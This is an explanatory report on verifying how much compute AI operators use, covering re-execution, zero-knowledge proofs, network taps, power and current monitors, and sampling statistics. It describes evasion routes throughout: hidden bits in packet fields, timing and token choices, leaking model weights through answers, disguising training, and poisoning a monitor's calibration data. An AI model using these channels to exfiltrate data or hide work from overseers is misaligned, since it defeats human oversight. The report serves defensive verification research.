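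These matches used a software library whose order of addition is known. PyTorch, the most common framework for AI programming, normally uses a different library. On an L40, up to 71% of the values in one step differed between the two libraries, usually by one or two units in the last binary place. Cankaya therefore catalogued which routine PyTorch's library chooses for each matrix size. With this catalogue, the program matched the A100, L40S and H100 in every test except the one with 100-token inputs on the H100. In that test, the H100 used a proprietary routine, and 37.9% of the values in one step differed.

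The computing power the verifier needs depends on how many samples it checks, not on how much computing the operator does. If an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random samples have a 96% chance of including at least one falsified record. Cankaya estimates that checking this many requests a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, needs the arithmetic capacity of about 3 server CPUs. A pessimistic case with more and longer requests needs 275. He adds that imitating the GPU's rounding probably multiplies both numbers by at least ten, to at least 30 and 2,750 CPUs. Even 2,750 CPUs seems affordable for a government, though nobody has measured how many are actually needed.

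This evidence is indirect for a report about training. Training also runs the model backwards to work out how to change the weights, and some of the software for this adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable replacements exist, and Cankaya notes that some frontier developers already prefer them. His CPU program also doesn't yet cover *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. He says most frontier models are of this type. Repeated runs of several such models on GPUs did match.

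### What a tolerance leaves room for

If the verifier accepts small differences, the operator can make any change undetected as long as its effect is smaller than the tolerance. Cankaya measured which changes the verifier could detect by re-running the work on a different generation of GPU. The table shows the ratio of each change's effect to the normal difference between the A100 and H100. The verifier can't detect a change with a ratio near 1.

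| Undeclared change | Effect relative to the normal difference |
|---|---|
| Different method of compressing the weights | 26.7 |
| Different attention software | 10.5 |
| Different batch size | 1.08 |
| Different number of GPUs sharing each calculation | 0.90 |

The batch size matters most for compute reports because an operator could add undeclared requests to every declared batch, and the declared outputs would still pass an approximate check.

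An exact check can often detect the extra requests, because a different batch size usually changes the rounding. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference to the results when the models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers, including DeepSeek, deliberately use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on batch size.

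### Proofs that reveal no data

Re-execution needs a place where someone can load the operator's weights and data. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes this need by convincing the verifier that a calculation on committed data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. The prover turns the calculation into equations and commits to all the intermediate values. It then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

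Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of *low-rank fine-tuning*, which trains a small addition to a fixed model, took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the whole example run would take 7.2 billion chip-hours.

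Part of the reason is that the proofs use whole numbers of up to 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues report allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

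Model size no longer rules out proving inference. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof system for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, though the system runs on CPUs and is still computationally intensive. For training, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions Kaizen, an earlier system whose proof of a neural network's training is only 1.63 megabytes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of frontier training become practical if they cover random samples instead of every operation. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights. At every step, it also commits to six sets of intermediate values per layer, while devices on the network hash the traffic between servers. Once the log is fixed, the auditor reveals which steps and values it will check. The developer re-runs those steps and proves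 in zero knowledge that the sampled values are correct, including the GPU's rounding. For each matrix product, the proof covers 4,605 random entries. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10^−20.

This would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Most of the extra cost comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. In tests of this part on a much smaller model, Llama 7B, with eight H100s, training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192, so longer sequences could push the cost above the estimate. The hashing is supposed to add 0.5% to 1.5% with an optimised program, but a simpler version adds 1.6% to 3.3%.

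The estimate also includes $326,000 for the proofs, which pays for ten complete training steps and many smaller checks. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. If an operator falsified 1% of the steps, the auditor would have to sample 1,000 steps to reduce the chance of missing the falsification to about 4 in 100,000. At that price, proving the sampled steps could cost up to $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. An operator that falsified a single step would probably still escape detection, as it would with ordinary re-execution.

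Checking only whether a run exceeded a compute threshold should be much cheaper, at $15,000 to $25,000. A model larger than declared would not match the committed weights, and extra training steps would show up in the network traffic. If the developer used 5% more data than it declared, 95 random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of finding some of the extra data.

The design covers only the initial training of dense models. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic between GPUs in the same server.

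Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Their first target is a model with just a million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months of their June 2026 paper, which seems optimistic because so much of the system is untested.

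### When, on which chip, and what else

If the verified segments form an unbroken chain from random initial weights to the finished model, the verifier can count the parameters and tokens and calculate the training compute without measuring time. Re-execution is therefore a better check on the amount of computation than on the hours. An operator that reported 30 days of training as 28.5 days at higher utilisation would pass every re-run despite misstating the hours, but its FLOP figure would be correct.

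The calculation produces the same bits whether the operator ran it in March or in May. To establish when it ran, the verifier still needs a commitment and a nonce that affects the calculation itself.

A match doesn't identify the chip either. In Cankaya's tests, different cards of the same model produced identical bits, and the H100's output matched that of the newer H200. The operator could have done the work on undeclared chips of the same generation and entered it in the declared cluster's log. A snapshot signed by the chip would connect the work to that chip, unless the owner has extracted the key.

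A correct entry also doesn't rule out other work on the same chips. Shavit points out that a company could publish hashed transcripts of its large runs and still have trained models it didn't disclose. Random snapshots from every chip would make this harder to hide, and filling the spare memory would leave less room for a second model. If an entry lists a chip as idle, there is no calculation to repeat, so the verifier has to compare the entry with something the operator didn't write, such as a record of the chip's network traffic or power use.

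## Evidence recorded outside the chips: network taps and power measurement

An operator can write anything in its own log, but its chips still have to draw electricity and exchange data. A *network tap* copies or hashes the traffic on a data link, and a meter or probe on a power cable records the equipment's electricity use. The operator decides what passes through the cable, but it can't rewrite the recording afterwards. If it disables the recorder, the verifier sees a gap. Neither device needs a new chip design, so a verifier could add both to existing data centres.

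### One request through a tap

Cankaya's working paper follows a single request through such a system. It assumes a group of AI servers whose only outside connection runs through a network tap.

1. A user's question enters over the link, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap receives both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with other users' traffic, file transfers and staff logins.
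2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets, without interpreting the content.
3. The hashes leave by optical fibre. A *passive splitter* divides the light so that the operator and the verifier receive the same hashes. Each side stamps them with its own clock on arrival and stores them.
4. The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic. If the results match, the tap has sent the verifier only the agreed hashes.
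5. The operator keeps the original data on site, or the means to regenerate it, and writes a *manifest* that states which hashes belong to which questions and answers.

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light passes from one into the other. It has no logic that could hide a malicious function, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Both sides can therefore trust the splitter without trusting each other's chips.

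The manifest is necessary because the packets are hashed in groups that don't line up with individual answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. To explain the first hash, the operator has to produce both answers.

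The verifier can later challenge any stored hash. The operator then loads the data behind it into an isolated room on its own premises, where computers from both sides check it against the hash and re-execute the declared work. If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the challenge. If the re-execution gives a different answer, or the two sides' computers disagree, the parties investigate.

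### Timestamps on receipt

The hashes are timestamped on receipt, not by the tap. Nobody can check the last few digits of a very precise time, so a dishonest verifier could have its tap use those digits to leak the operator's data. Timestamping on receipt also means the verifier doesn't need the operator's clock.

A hash in the operator's own log shows only that the data existed by a certain time. A tap hashes traffic as it passes, so its hash also shows that the data crossed the link shortly before the hash arrived. The operator owns the equipment that forwards the hashes and could try to delay them, but if the operator must forward them on a fixed schedule, a delay would leave a gap.

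These times show when the traffic crossed the tap, but the operator could have done the computing earlier. An unpredictable question works like a nonce, because the operator can't calculate the answer before it knows the question. The work on the answer must then have taken place between the question's arrival and the answer's departure. Since the operator could invent users and write their questions in advance, the verifier would get better evidence by sending some questions of its own.

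### A gateway for a whole data centre

Cankaya and colleagues propose a larger version of the tap, called a *Secure Gateway Device*, for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It would normally sit just inside the point where the operator decrypts traffic, so that it hashes readable data. If the traffic stays encrypted inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the operator keeps the keys to answer later challenges.

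Hashing alone doesn't stop an operator from hiding messages in the technical details of its traffic. For example, a server opening a connection picks one of about 28,000 port numbers. That choice can carry nearly 15 hidden bits, and re-executing the AI work would not reveal them.

The gateway therefore overwrites such fields. It can't use predictable values, because outsiders could exploit them to hijack connections. It also can't let either side choose the values, because that side could then hide messages in them. The two sides instead generate random numbers together:

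1. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Both sides reveal their numbers.
3. They combine the two numbers with XOR.

If the operator picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in strict order. Each side can use its own splitter to check that the gateway inserts the right ones.

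Packets can also carry a message in their timing or order. To prevent this, the gateway holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, with a set number per connection and the connections in a standard order. The operator could still send a few bits by choosing when to open or close a connection.

For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token leaves in its own 200-byte message:

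100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second, or 320 gigabits a second

Twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits a second and would occupy 13% of a reprogrammable chip that costs around $4,000. Storing a year of this output would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which is estimated to be less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The storage estimate is deliberately high, because most of each 200-byte message is packaging that the operator could regenerate.

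The gateway is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues have run it only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, or roughly 1/8,000 of the estimated traffic. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because other engineers have built devices that rewrite packet details at 100 gigabits a second. It is less certain whether the complete system would withstand skilled attackers, and the designers call for specialists to try to break it.

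### Why predictable answers leave less room

An operator could also hide a message in the answers. A language model usually picks each token at random from several plausible candidates, but a dishonest operator could pick tokens that encode the message. Choosing among eight equally likely tokens can convey three bits, because three bits have eight possible combinations. A 1,000-token answer could therefore carry 3,000 hidden bits if there were eight equally likely options for every token, 1,000 bits if there were two, and none if there were only one.

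In general, if the verifier's re-execution gives probability *p* to the token that actually appeared, then:

unexplained information = −log₂(*p*) bits

A token that the verifier predicted with 99% probability leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses this relationship to limit how much data an operator could secretly send out. All traffic passes through a *verifier interlock*, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. The operator could show this on its own computers inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, on the verifier's computers inside an enclosure that the operator controls, or through a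 zero-knowledge proof.

The gateway removes hidden messages from the technical details of the traffic, while the interlock would measure how much room for them remains in the content. The interlock proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

The best available estimate comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which considers an attacker who controls an AI server and steals the model's weights by hiding them in its answers. A company can limit other outgoing traffic, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that it can't easily restrict the answers, because they are the product it sells. If the verifier knows the *seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices, it can repeat those choices almost exactly.

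Cankaya and colleagues derive from their results a remaining capacity of about 0.1 bits per token, compared with a maximum of about 17 for the model tested. Even so, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about nine days to leak the 200 gigabytes of weights in a 100-billion-parameter model. Both estimates assume that every GPU is producing text at full speed and that the operator controls all of that text.

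The check leaves room for the 0.1 bits because it tolerates small rounding differences. Exact re-execution could bring the figure close to zero, since the verifier would then accept only one token at each step. An operator could still use a much smaller channel by cutting off an answer at a chosen token and blaming a hardware failure. Each cutoff conveys up to 13 bits if the answer could have been 8,000 tokens long. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at normal failure rates, a 200,000-GPU cluster could send about 1,000 bits a day this way.

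### Work that stays inside the cluster

These limits apply to results leaving the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway doesn't directly prevent hidden work inside the cluster, and they don't restrict hidden messages going in. The hidden work might need to send out very little. For example, an operator could run a long series of undeclared experiments and export only the best settings, which might fit into a few hundred bits.

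This is a serious gap for a compute usage report, because an operation counts whether or not its result leaves the data centre. The design also assumes that the data centre is mainly used to answer customers' questions. In the 10,000-chip training run, the gateway would record training data going in and a finished model coming out weeks later. An extra 36 hours of training on data already inside would barely change the amount of traffic, so the verifier would have to re-execute parts of the training to find the extra hours.

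Taps on the links between servers would show more, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. These links carry far more data than the outside connection, and delays on them slow the computing. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe such taps in later work. If a run were spread over several data centres, the verifier would need taps at every site to match data leaving one with data arriving at another.

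### Chip-hours from an electricity meter

A power meter records activity even if no data leaves the building. Suppose a busy H100 draws 600 watts more than an idle one. If 10,000 of them trained a model for 36 hours while the log listed them as idle, they would use 216 megawatt-hours more than the log implies, which would be obvious on a meter at the building's supply. If the meter were connected to the verifier's clock, it would also show when the extra use began and ended.

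Converting energy into chip-hours is less reliable:

chip-hours = energy ÷ average power of a busy chip

If the chips in the example run average 500 watts, its 7.2 million chip-hours use 3.6 gigawatt-hours. An operator that reports 5% fewer hours can account for the same energy by claiming an average of 526 watts. That claim would be hard to disprove from the total energy alone, because power depends on the software, the temperature and the chip's settings. The meter is therefore most useful for detecting busy hours reported as idle, and much less useful when the operator admits the chips were busy but misstates what they were doing.

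Counting operations from power draw is harder still, because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on Nvidia A100 GPUs and found that it ranged from 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 32-bit numbers to 0.79 for 8-bit zeros, a factor of about 25. With 16-bit numbers alone, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values being multiplied.

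A dishonest operator can exploit this range. It runs the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation and lets the verifier believe that it cost 2.19. The difference pays for hidden work, and a hidden 8-bit operation can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. Each declared operation therefore frees enough energy for about two hidden ones. The energy used by idle equipment provides further cover, since an A100 with nothing running drew anywhere from 63 to 96 watts depending on its recent activity. Together:

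hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of cost per declared operation + range of idle energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues combine the two limits and find that, in the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If H100s behaved like the A100s in the study, the hidden work alongside a declared job at 40% utilisation could reach 111% of capacity, nearly three times the declared work.

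This limit may be unreachable, because it assumes the most favourable value for every quantity at once. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy and still hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. With further restrictions, including re-execution of the declared work under known chip settings, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. For the example cluster, 5.9% of capacity over 30 days is about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 15% of the declared run. Hiding 2.5% of the run is enough to bring the reported total below the European threshold.

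These results come from the GPU's own energy counter, which the researchers trusted as a laboratory instrument, so they don't show how accurate an outside meter would be. The limit also assumes that the declared work took place. Baker and colleagues describe how an operator could cheat, for example by claiming to have run a job more often than it did, or by submitting code that includes calculations with no effect and then skipping those calculations. The operator could then use the saved energy for hidden work.

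### Patterns in the supply current

A probe that samples a chip's supply current thousands of times a second can record how the current changes over time as well as the total. The pattern differs between training, which repeats the same cycle of calculation and model updates, and answering questions. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier first records the operator's permitted work and later looks for anything that differs from those recordings, so it needs no examples of cheating to build the monitor.

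Kimpson clamped a current probe to one supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data at about 200,000 samples a second. The permitted activities were idling, reading prompts, and *decoding*, the stage when a language model generates its answer. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows, scored how unusual each one was, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

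The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both on the GPU at once. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with decoding, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episode lasted 5.1 seconds.

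The evidence on false alarms is much more limited. The monitor raised none during declared decoding on the test day, but that lasted only 28.5 minutes, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. It raised one in 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, a verifier monitoring 10,000 chips with one monitor each would receive about 1,200 false alarms an hour.

Kimpson recorded decoding on four days over a five-day period, and its pattern stayed fairly stable when the monitor was built from recordings made on several days. In an exploratory test, a monitor built from a short recording on a single day flagged 29% of the decoding windows from other days. A verifier would therefore need several recording sessions, and might need to repeat them as the hardware aged or the software changed.

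The detector's scores for declared and undeclared work also overlapped slightly. In the hardest case, where hidden training shared the GPU with inference without enforced pauses, about 0.6% of the decoding windows on the test day looked more suspicious than the least suspicious training window. The overlap involved only the first window of each decoding run, so a verifier might be able to treat the start of a run separately. The margin was narrow, though, and the operator in the experiment didn't adapt its training to the detector.

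Some disguises made training harder to detect in earlier studies. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% from measurements inside the chip. When the training was a diluted form of low-rank fine-tuning, detection fell to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp and to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with a separate test that looked for each update to the model. Kimpson's recordings don't include the diluted fine-tuning.

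The operator can also corrupt the recordings of permitted work, a sample of which the verifier uses to set the alarm threshold. In Kimpson's experiment, the sample was about 28 minutes long. Adding 90 seconds of training to it raised the threshold so far that the monitor completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect, and there were no false alarms to warn the verifier. Running a known training job as a test didn't reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged undisguised training. To reveal it, the test job has to resemble the permitted work as closely as the hidden work would.

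An honest omission can have a similar effect. When Kimpson built the monitor from decoding alone, it flagged almost all idling as suspicious, so the mistake was easy to notice. When the monitor was trained on decoding but its threshold was set using idling as well, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

The pattern of electrical current is most useful for catching a usage report that misdescribes the work. If an operator labels two days of training as evaluation, an electricity meter would show only that the chips were busy, while a probe might show that the work was training. The probe wouldn't reveal extra operations within declared training. It also can't show on its own that an agreement was broken, since an alarm means only that the work differed from the recordings.

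The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and run on many GPUs at once, and Kimpson didn't test whether one probe could cover several chips. An operator that serves many models would also have to let the verifier record every kind of work it does.

### Guarded premises

A tap can record only the traffic on its own cable, so the verifier has to know that data has no other way out. A second fibre, a radio transmitter or a drive carried out by hand would bypass the gateway. A hidden generator or battery could also power chips without the meter recording it. The sensors have to be on the right cables, and the operator must not be able to move them.

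Cankaya therefore requires physical security. Guards or cameras would continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers, and inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters and other optical parts. He wants these parts to be replaceable during operation so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning.

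This arrangement is demanding, but it requires different checks than trusted chips do. An inspector can find an extra cable by looking for it, while even an electron microscope might miss a hidden change inside a modern processor. A state that allows no foreign inspectors or guards on its premises couldn't use taps in this form.

### Objections from operators

Operators would have good reason to worry about their secrets because the verifier, although it receives only hashes, could guess very short messages, just as it could guess the start times in an unprotected log. A single token has only about 200,000 possible values. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. To make guessing impractical, they recommend at least ten tokens per message, or about 100 packets per hash.

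The tap also adds a new device that handles all of the operator's data and that an attacker might take over. Cankaya proposes giving it simple functions that nobody can reprogram, and sending the operator a copy of everything it transmits. Even a compromised tap would then struggle to send out secrets unnoticed. The verifier's computers could still be used to leak data one bit at a time by deliberately making a check fail, so he suggests that the two sides agree in advance how many such failures to tolerate.

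Keeping customers' conversations for later checks creates a privacy risk even if the conversations never leave the site. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this concern, particularly for user data, and say there are several ways to reduce it. But an operator that deletes conversations quickly would have to keep at least some of them longer, or be able to recreate them.

Cankaya expects operators to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He favours parts already on the market, so that installation would take weeks or months. The gateway's designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Neither estimate covers the cost of guards, inspections and false alarms at a full-sized site.

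Power measurements raise a confidentiality problem that hashing doesn't solve, because the verifier needs the actual readings. As Kimpson and colleagues note, researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover the design and settings of AI models. A building's electricity meter would probably reveal little of this, but a probe taking 200,000 samples a second might reveal a lot. The two sides could analyse the readings on site and release only an alarm, as Cankaya proposes for the radio and sound sensors. They would then need to check the computer that does the analysis as carefully as the tap.

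## How much undeclared compute can remain

Taps, meters and re-execution each confirm part of what a cluster did. A verifier can subtract the confirmed work from the cluster's total capacity to find how much compute could have gone undetected. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*, a term others had used for estimating how much compute a customer consumed. Baker and colleagues also compare the total with the declared uses.

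Idle time also has to be counted. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor, which signs receipts for jobs, could confirm when a chip was idle or offline, so that the receipts and confirmations together account for the data centre's full capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the operator can then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation.

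### The remainder in the example cluster

The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the verifier confirms what they were doing for 95% of that time. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 500 chips running all month. At the declared utilisation of 40%, they could perform:

360,000 × 3,600 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP

A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 20 months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the peak rate, would reduce this to about 10 months, so the verifier should calculate with the fastest plausible rate, not the declared one.

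Accounting for the same percentage of chip-hours gives much less assurance when the operator is larger. With 100,000 chips, an operator could use an unexplained 5% to complete a hidden run every two months. To keep the interval at 20 months, the verifier would have to account for 99.5% of the chip-hours.

The unexplained time also leaves open whether a run close to a threshold crossed it. The example run exceeds the European threshold only in its last 18 hours. Those hours use 180,000 chip-hours, half of the unexplained time. Accounting for 95% of the cluster would make a second run of the same size very slow, but the operator could still have understated the first run by enough to put it below the threshold.

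### Why operations are harder to count than chip-hours

A verifier can count active chip-hours fairly well with electricity meters, but re-execution confirms a number of operations. To find out how many chip-hours those operations explain, the verifier has to assume a utilisation:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the verifier assumes 40% for the example run, the declared 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP would take all 7.2 million chip-hours. But an operator that had secretly reached 50% would need only 5.76 million for the same work. It could use the other 1.44 million for about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month, and would finish a hidden run in four months instead of 20.

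The verifier can prevent this by assuming 50%, but an honest operator that runs at 40% would then be unable to explain 1.44 million chip-hours, a fifth of its total.

To limit these false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that operators achieve in practice on similar work, rather than a theoretical maximum. The verifier could also help the operator reach that level, perhaps in return for payment, since the operator would save money. Between rival states, this help would mean handing over technology, but Baker and colleagues expect the gains to be limited because training runs already commonly reach about 50% utilisation.

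Some operators also have good reasons to run below the optimum, such as giving users faster replies. Weather can also affect throughput. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training. In the example cluster, 2% is 144,000 chip-hours, most of the 180,000 that matter for the threshold.

A verifier could instead estimate the operations the hardware performed, for example from its power use. This count includes repeated calculations, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10^25 FLOP uses 1.5 × 10^25. An operator with enough memory to avoid the repeats could do hidden work in their place, up to half the size of the declared run.

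Here the verifier has to choose how many hardware operations to allow for each declared one:

hardware operations accounted for = declared operations × allowed ratio

A ratio of 1.5 leaves the gap open, while a ratio of 1 closes it but leaves an honest operator that repeats calculations unable to explain a third of its operations. Baker and colleagues propose agreeing on a ratio that operators must not exceed. The strictest agreement would ban repeated calculations, which would make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally involves no such repeats.

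Power readings may also fit more than one job. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The readings from the first fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and those from the second fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator that ran 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, and keep the other results secret. Swapping the declared jobs between the servers would have doubled the output, so the verifier can reject this declaration and accept only those that leave little room for such improvements.

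Scher and Thiergart point out that limiting the connections between chips avoids the problem of counting operations. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an external link only fast enough for text, not for the data that chips exchange in training. No group could then contribute efficiently to a larger run, whatever its utilisation. On its own, a group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. However, the limit could hinder image or video inference, and it might fail if developers learn to train over slower links.

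### The chance of finding a false record

Most of the confirmed work is confirmed only by sampling. Suppose a share *f* of the records is false and a check of a false record exposes it with probability *q*, so that each random check has a chance *fq* of finding one. For *n* independent checks, the formula is then the same as for inspecting chip enclosures:

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *fq*)^*n*

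If 1% of the records are false and every check of a false record exposes it, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 checks for the same chance.

Because the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, even slow zero-knowledge proofs can be practical. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that serves a model with 13 billion parameters, and calculates that 100 additional GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day at the measured speed of an existing proof system. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would require about 1,000 additional GPUs for the same result, if the computation per proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size.

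Suppose the verifier checks 300 of the example cluster's 7.2 million hourly records at random and finds nothing wrong. If a check always exposes a false record (*q* = 1), the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false. One percent of the records is 72,000 chip-hours a month, and the hidden run would take eight years at that rate. If the checks expose only one false record in ten, the same result is compatible with 10% of the records being false, and the hidden run could finish in ten months.

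The value of *q* therefore matters as much as the number of checks, but it is often unknown. For example, no one has published how often the timing tests on GPUs miss violations.

A slow hidden run also has to escape repeated audits. Even if each monthly audit has only a 20% chance of finding it, a 20-month run would escape all of them about 1% of the time. This again assumes that the audits are independent, which they aren't if each one has the same blind spot.

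### What an alarm is worth

Checks can also fail when the operator is honest. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 26%

Over 12 such audits, the chance is 97%, so an honest operator should expect to have some explaining to do every year.

A single alarm in 300 checks is weak evidence of cheating. An honest operator has a 22% chance of causing exactly one. An operator with 1% false records has only a 12% chance, because it will usually cause more. Two alarms are much more suspicious, because the honest operator has only a 3% chance of causing exactly two, while the operator with false records has a 20% chance.

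More checks make it easier to tell an honest operator from one whose records are 1% false. If the verifier makes 1,000 checks and treats five or more alarms as a violation, it will wrongly accuse the honest operator about 0.4% of the time and catch the dishonest one more than 98% of the time.

Repeating a failed re-execution removes a false alarm only if the verifier's hardware caused the error. If the operator's chip caused it during the original run, every correct repeat will differ from the record.

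Baker and colleagues describe such hardware errors as very rare, citing two studies with rates of up to one and up to 30 random memory errors per billion device-hours. If each AI chip counted as one device, the higher rate would mean about one error every five months in the example cluster. But the real rate could be considerably higher, because the studies date from 2011 and 2015 and an AI chip contains many memory devices.

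### Errors that more checks don't reduce

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a mistake that affects every check in the same way.

| Source of error | Why more checks don't help | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown best speed | Every estimate uses the same wrong value | Better reference programs and a wider allowance |
| Untapped link | Its traffic never enters the sample | Inspection of the cabling |
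| Compromised meter | Every reading can contain the same falsehood | A separate meter from another supplier |
| Undeclared chips elsewhere | Their work isn't in the operator's records | Tracking chips from the factory |

In the detection formula, *q* is zero for work that the operator hides in one of these ways, so the chance of detection is zero regardless of the number of checks.

Undeclared chips could easily supply more compute than the unexplained 5% at the declared site. With 1,000 undeclared H100s at 40% utilisation, an operator could complete a hidden run in about ten months, even if it accounted for every hour of the declared cluster. If it also used the unexplained 5%, the run would take about six and a half months.

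Scher and Thiergart expect tracking the chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer could spread a run over many small sites.

### When several layers fail together

A verifier can depend less on any one method by combining several. If three methods each miss a violation 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

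Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but they say operators can probably get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

Methods that look separate may share a weakness. An operator that extracts the chips' signing keys can forge attestation reports, meter readings and location checks. A flaw in the cluster where the verifier analyses its evidence could affect evidence from both the taps and the physical sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews fail if the operator employs only loyal staff on the hidden project.

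If *c* is the chance that a shared weakness defeats every layer, and *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the chances that each layer otherwise misses the violation:

chance of missing it = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

If the three methods above had a 5% chance of sharing a weakness, they would together miss the violation 5.8% of the time instead of 0.8%. Adding more methods with the same weakness could never bring that rate below 5%, so removing the weakness would help more than adding a fourth method.

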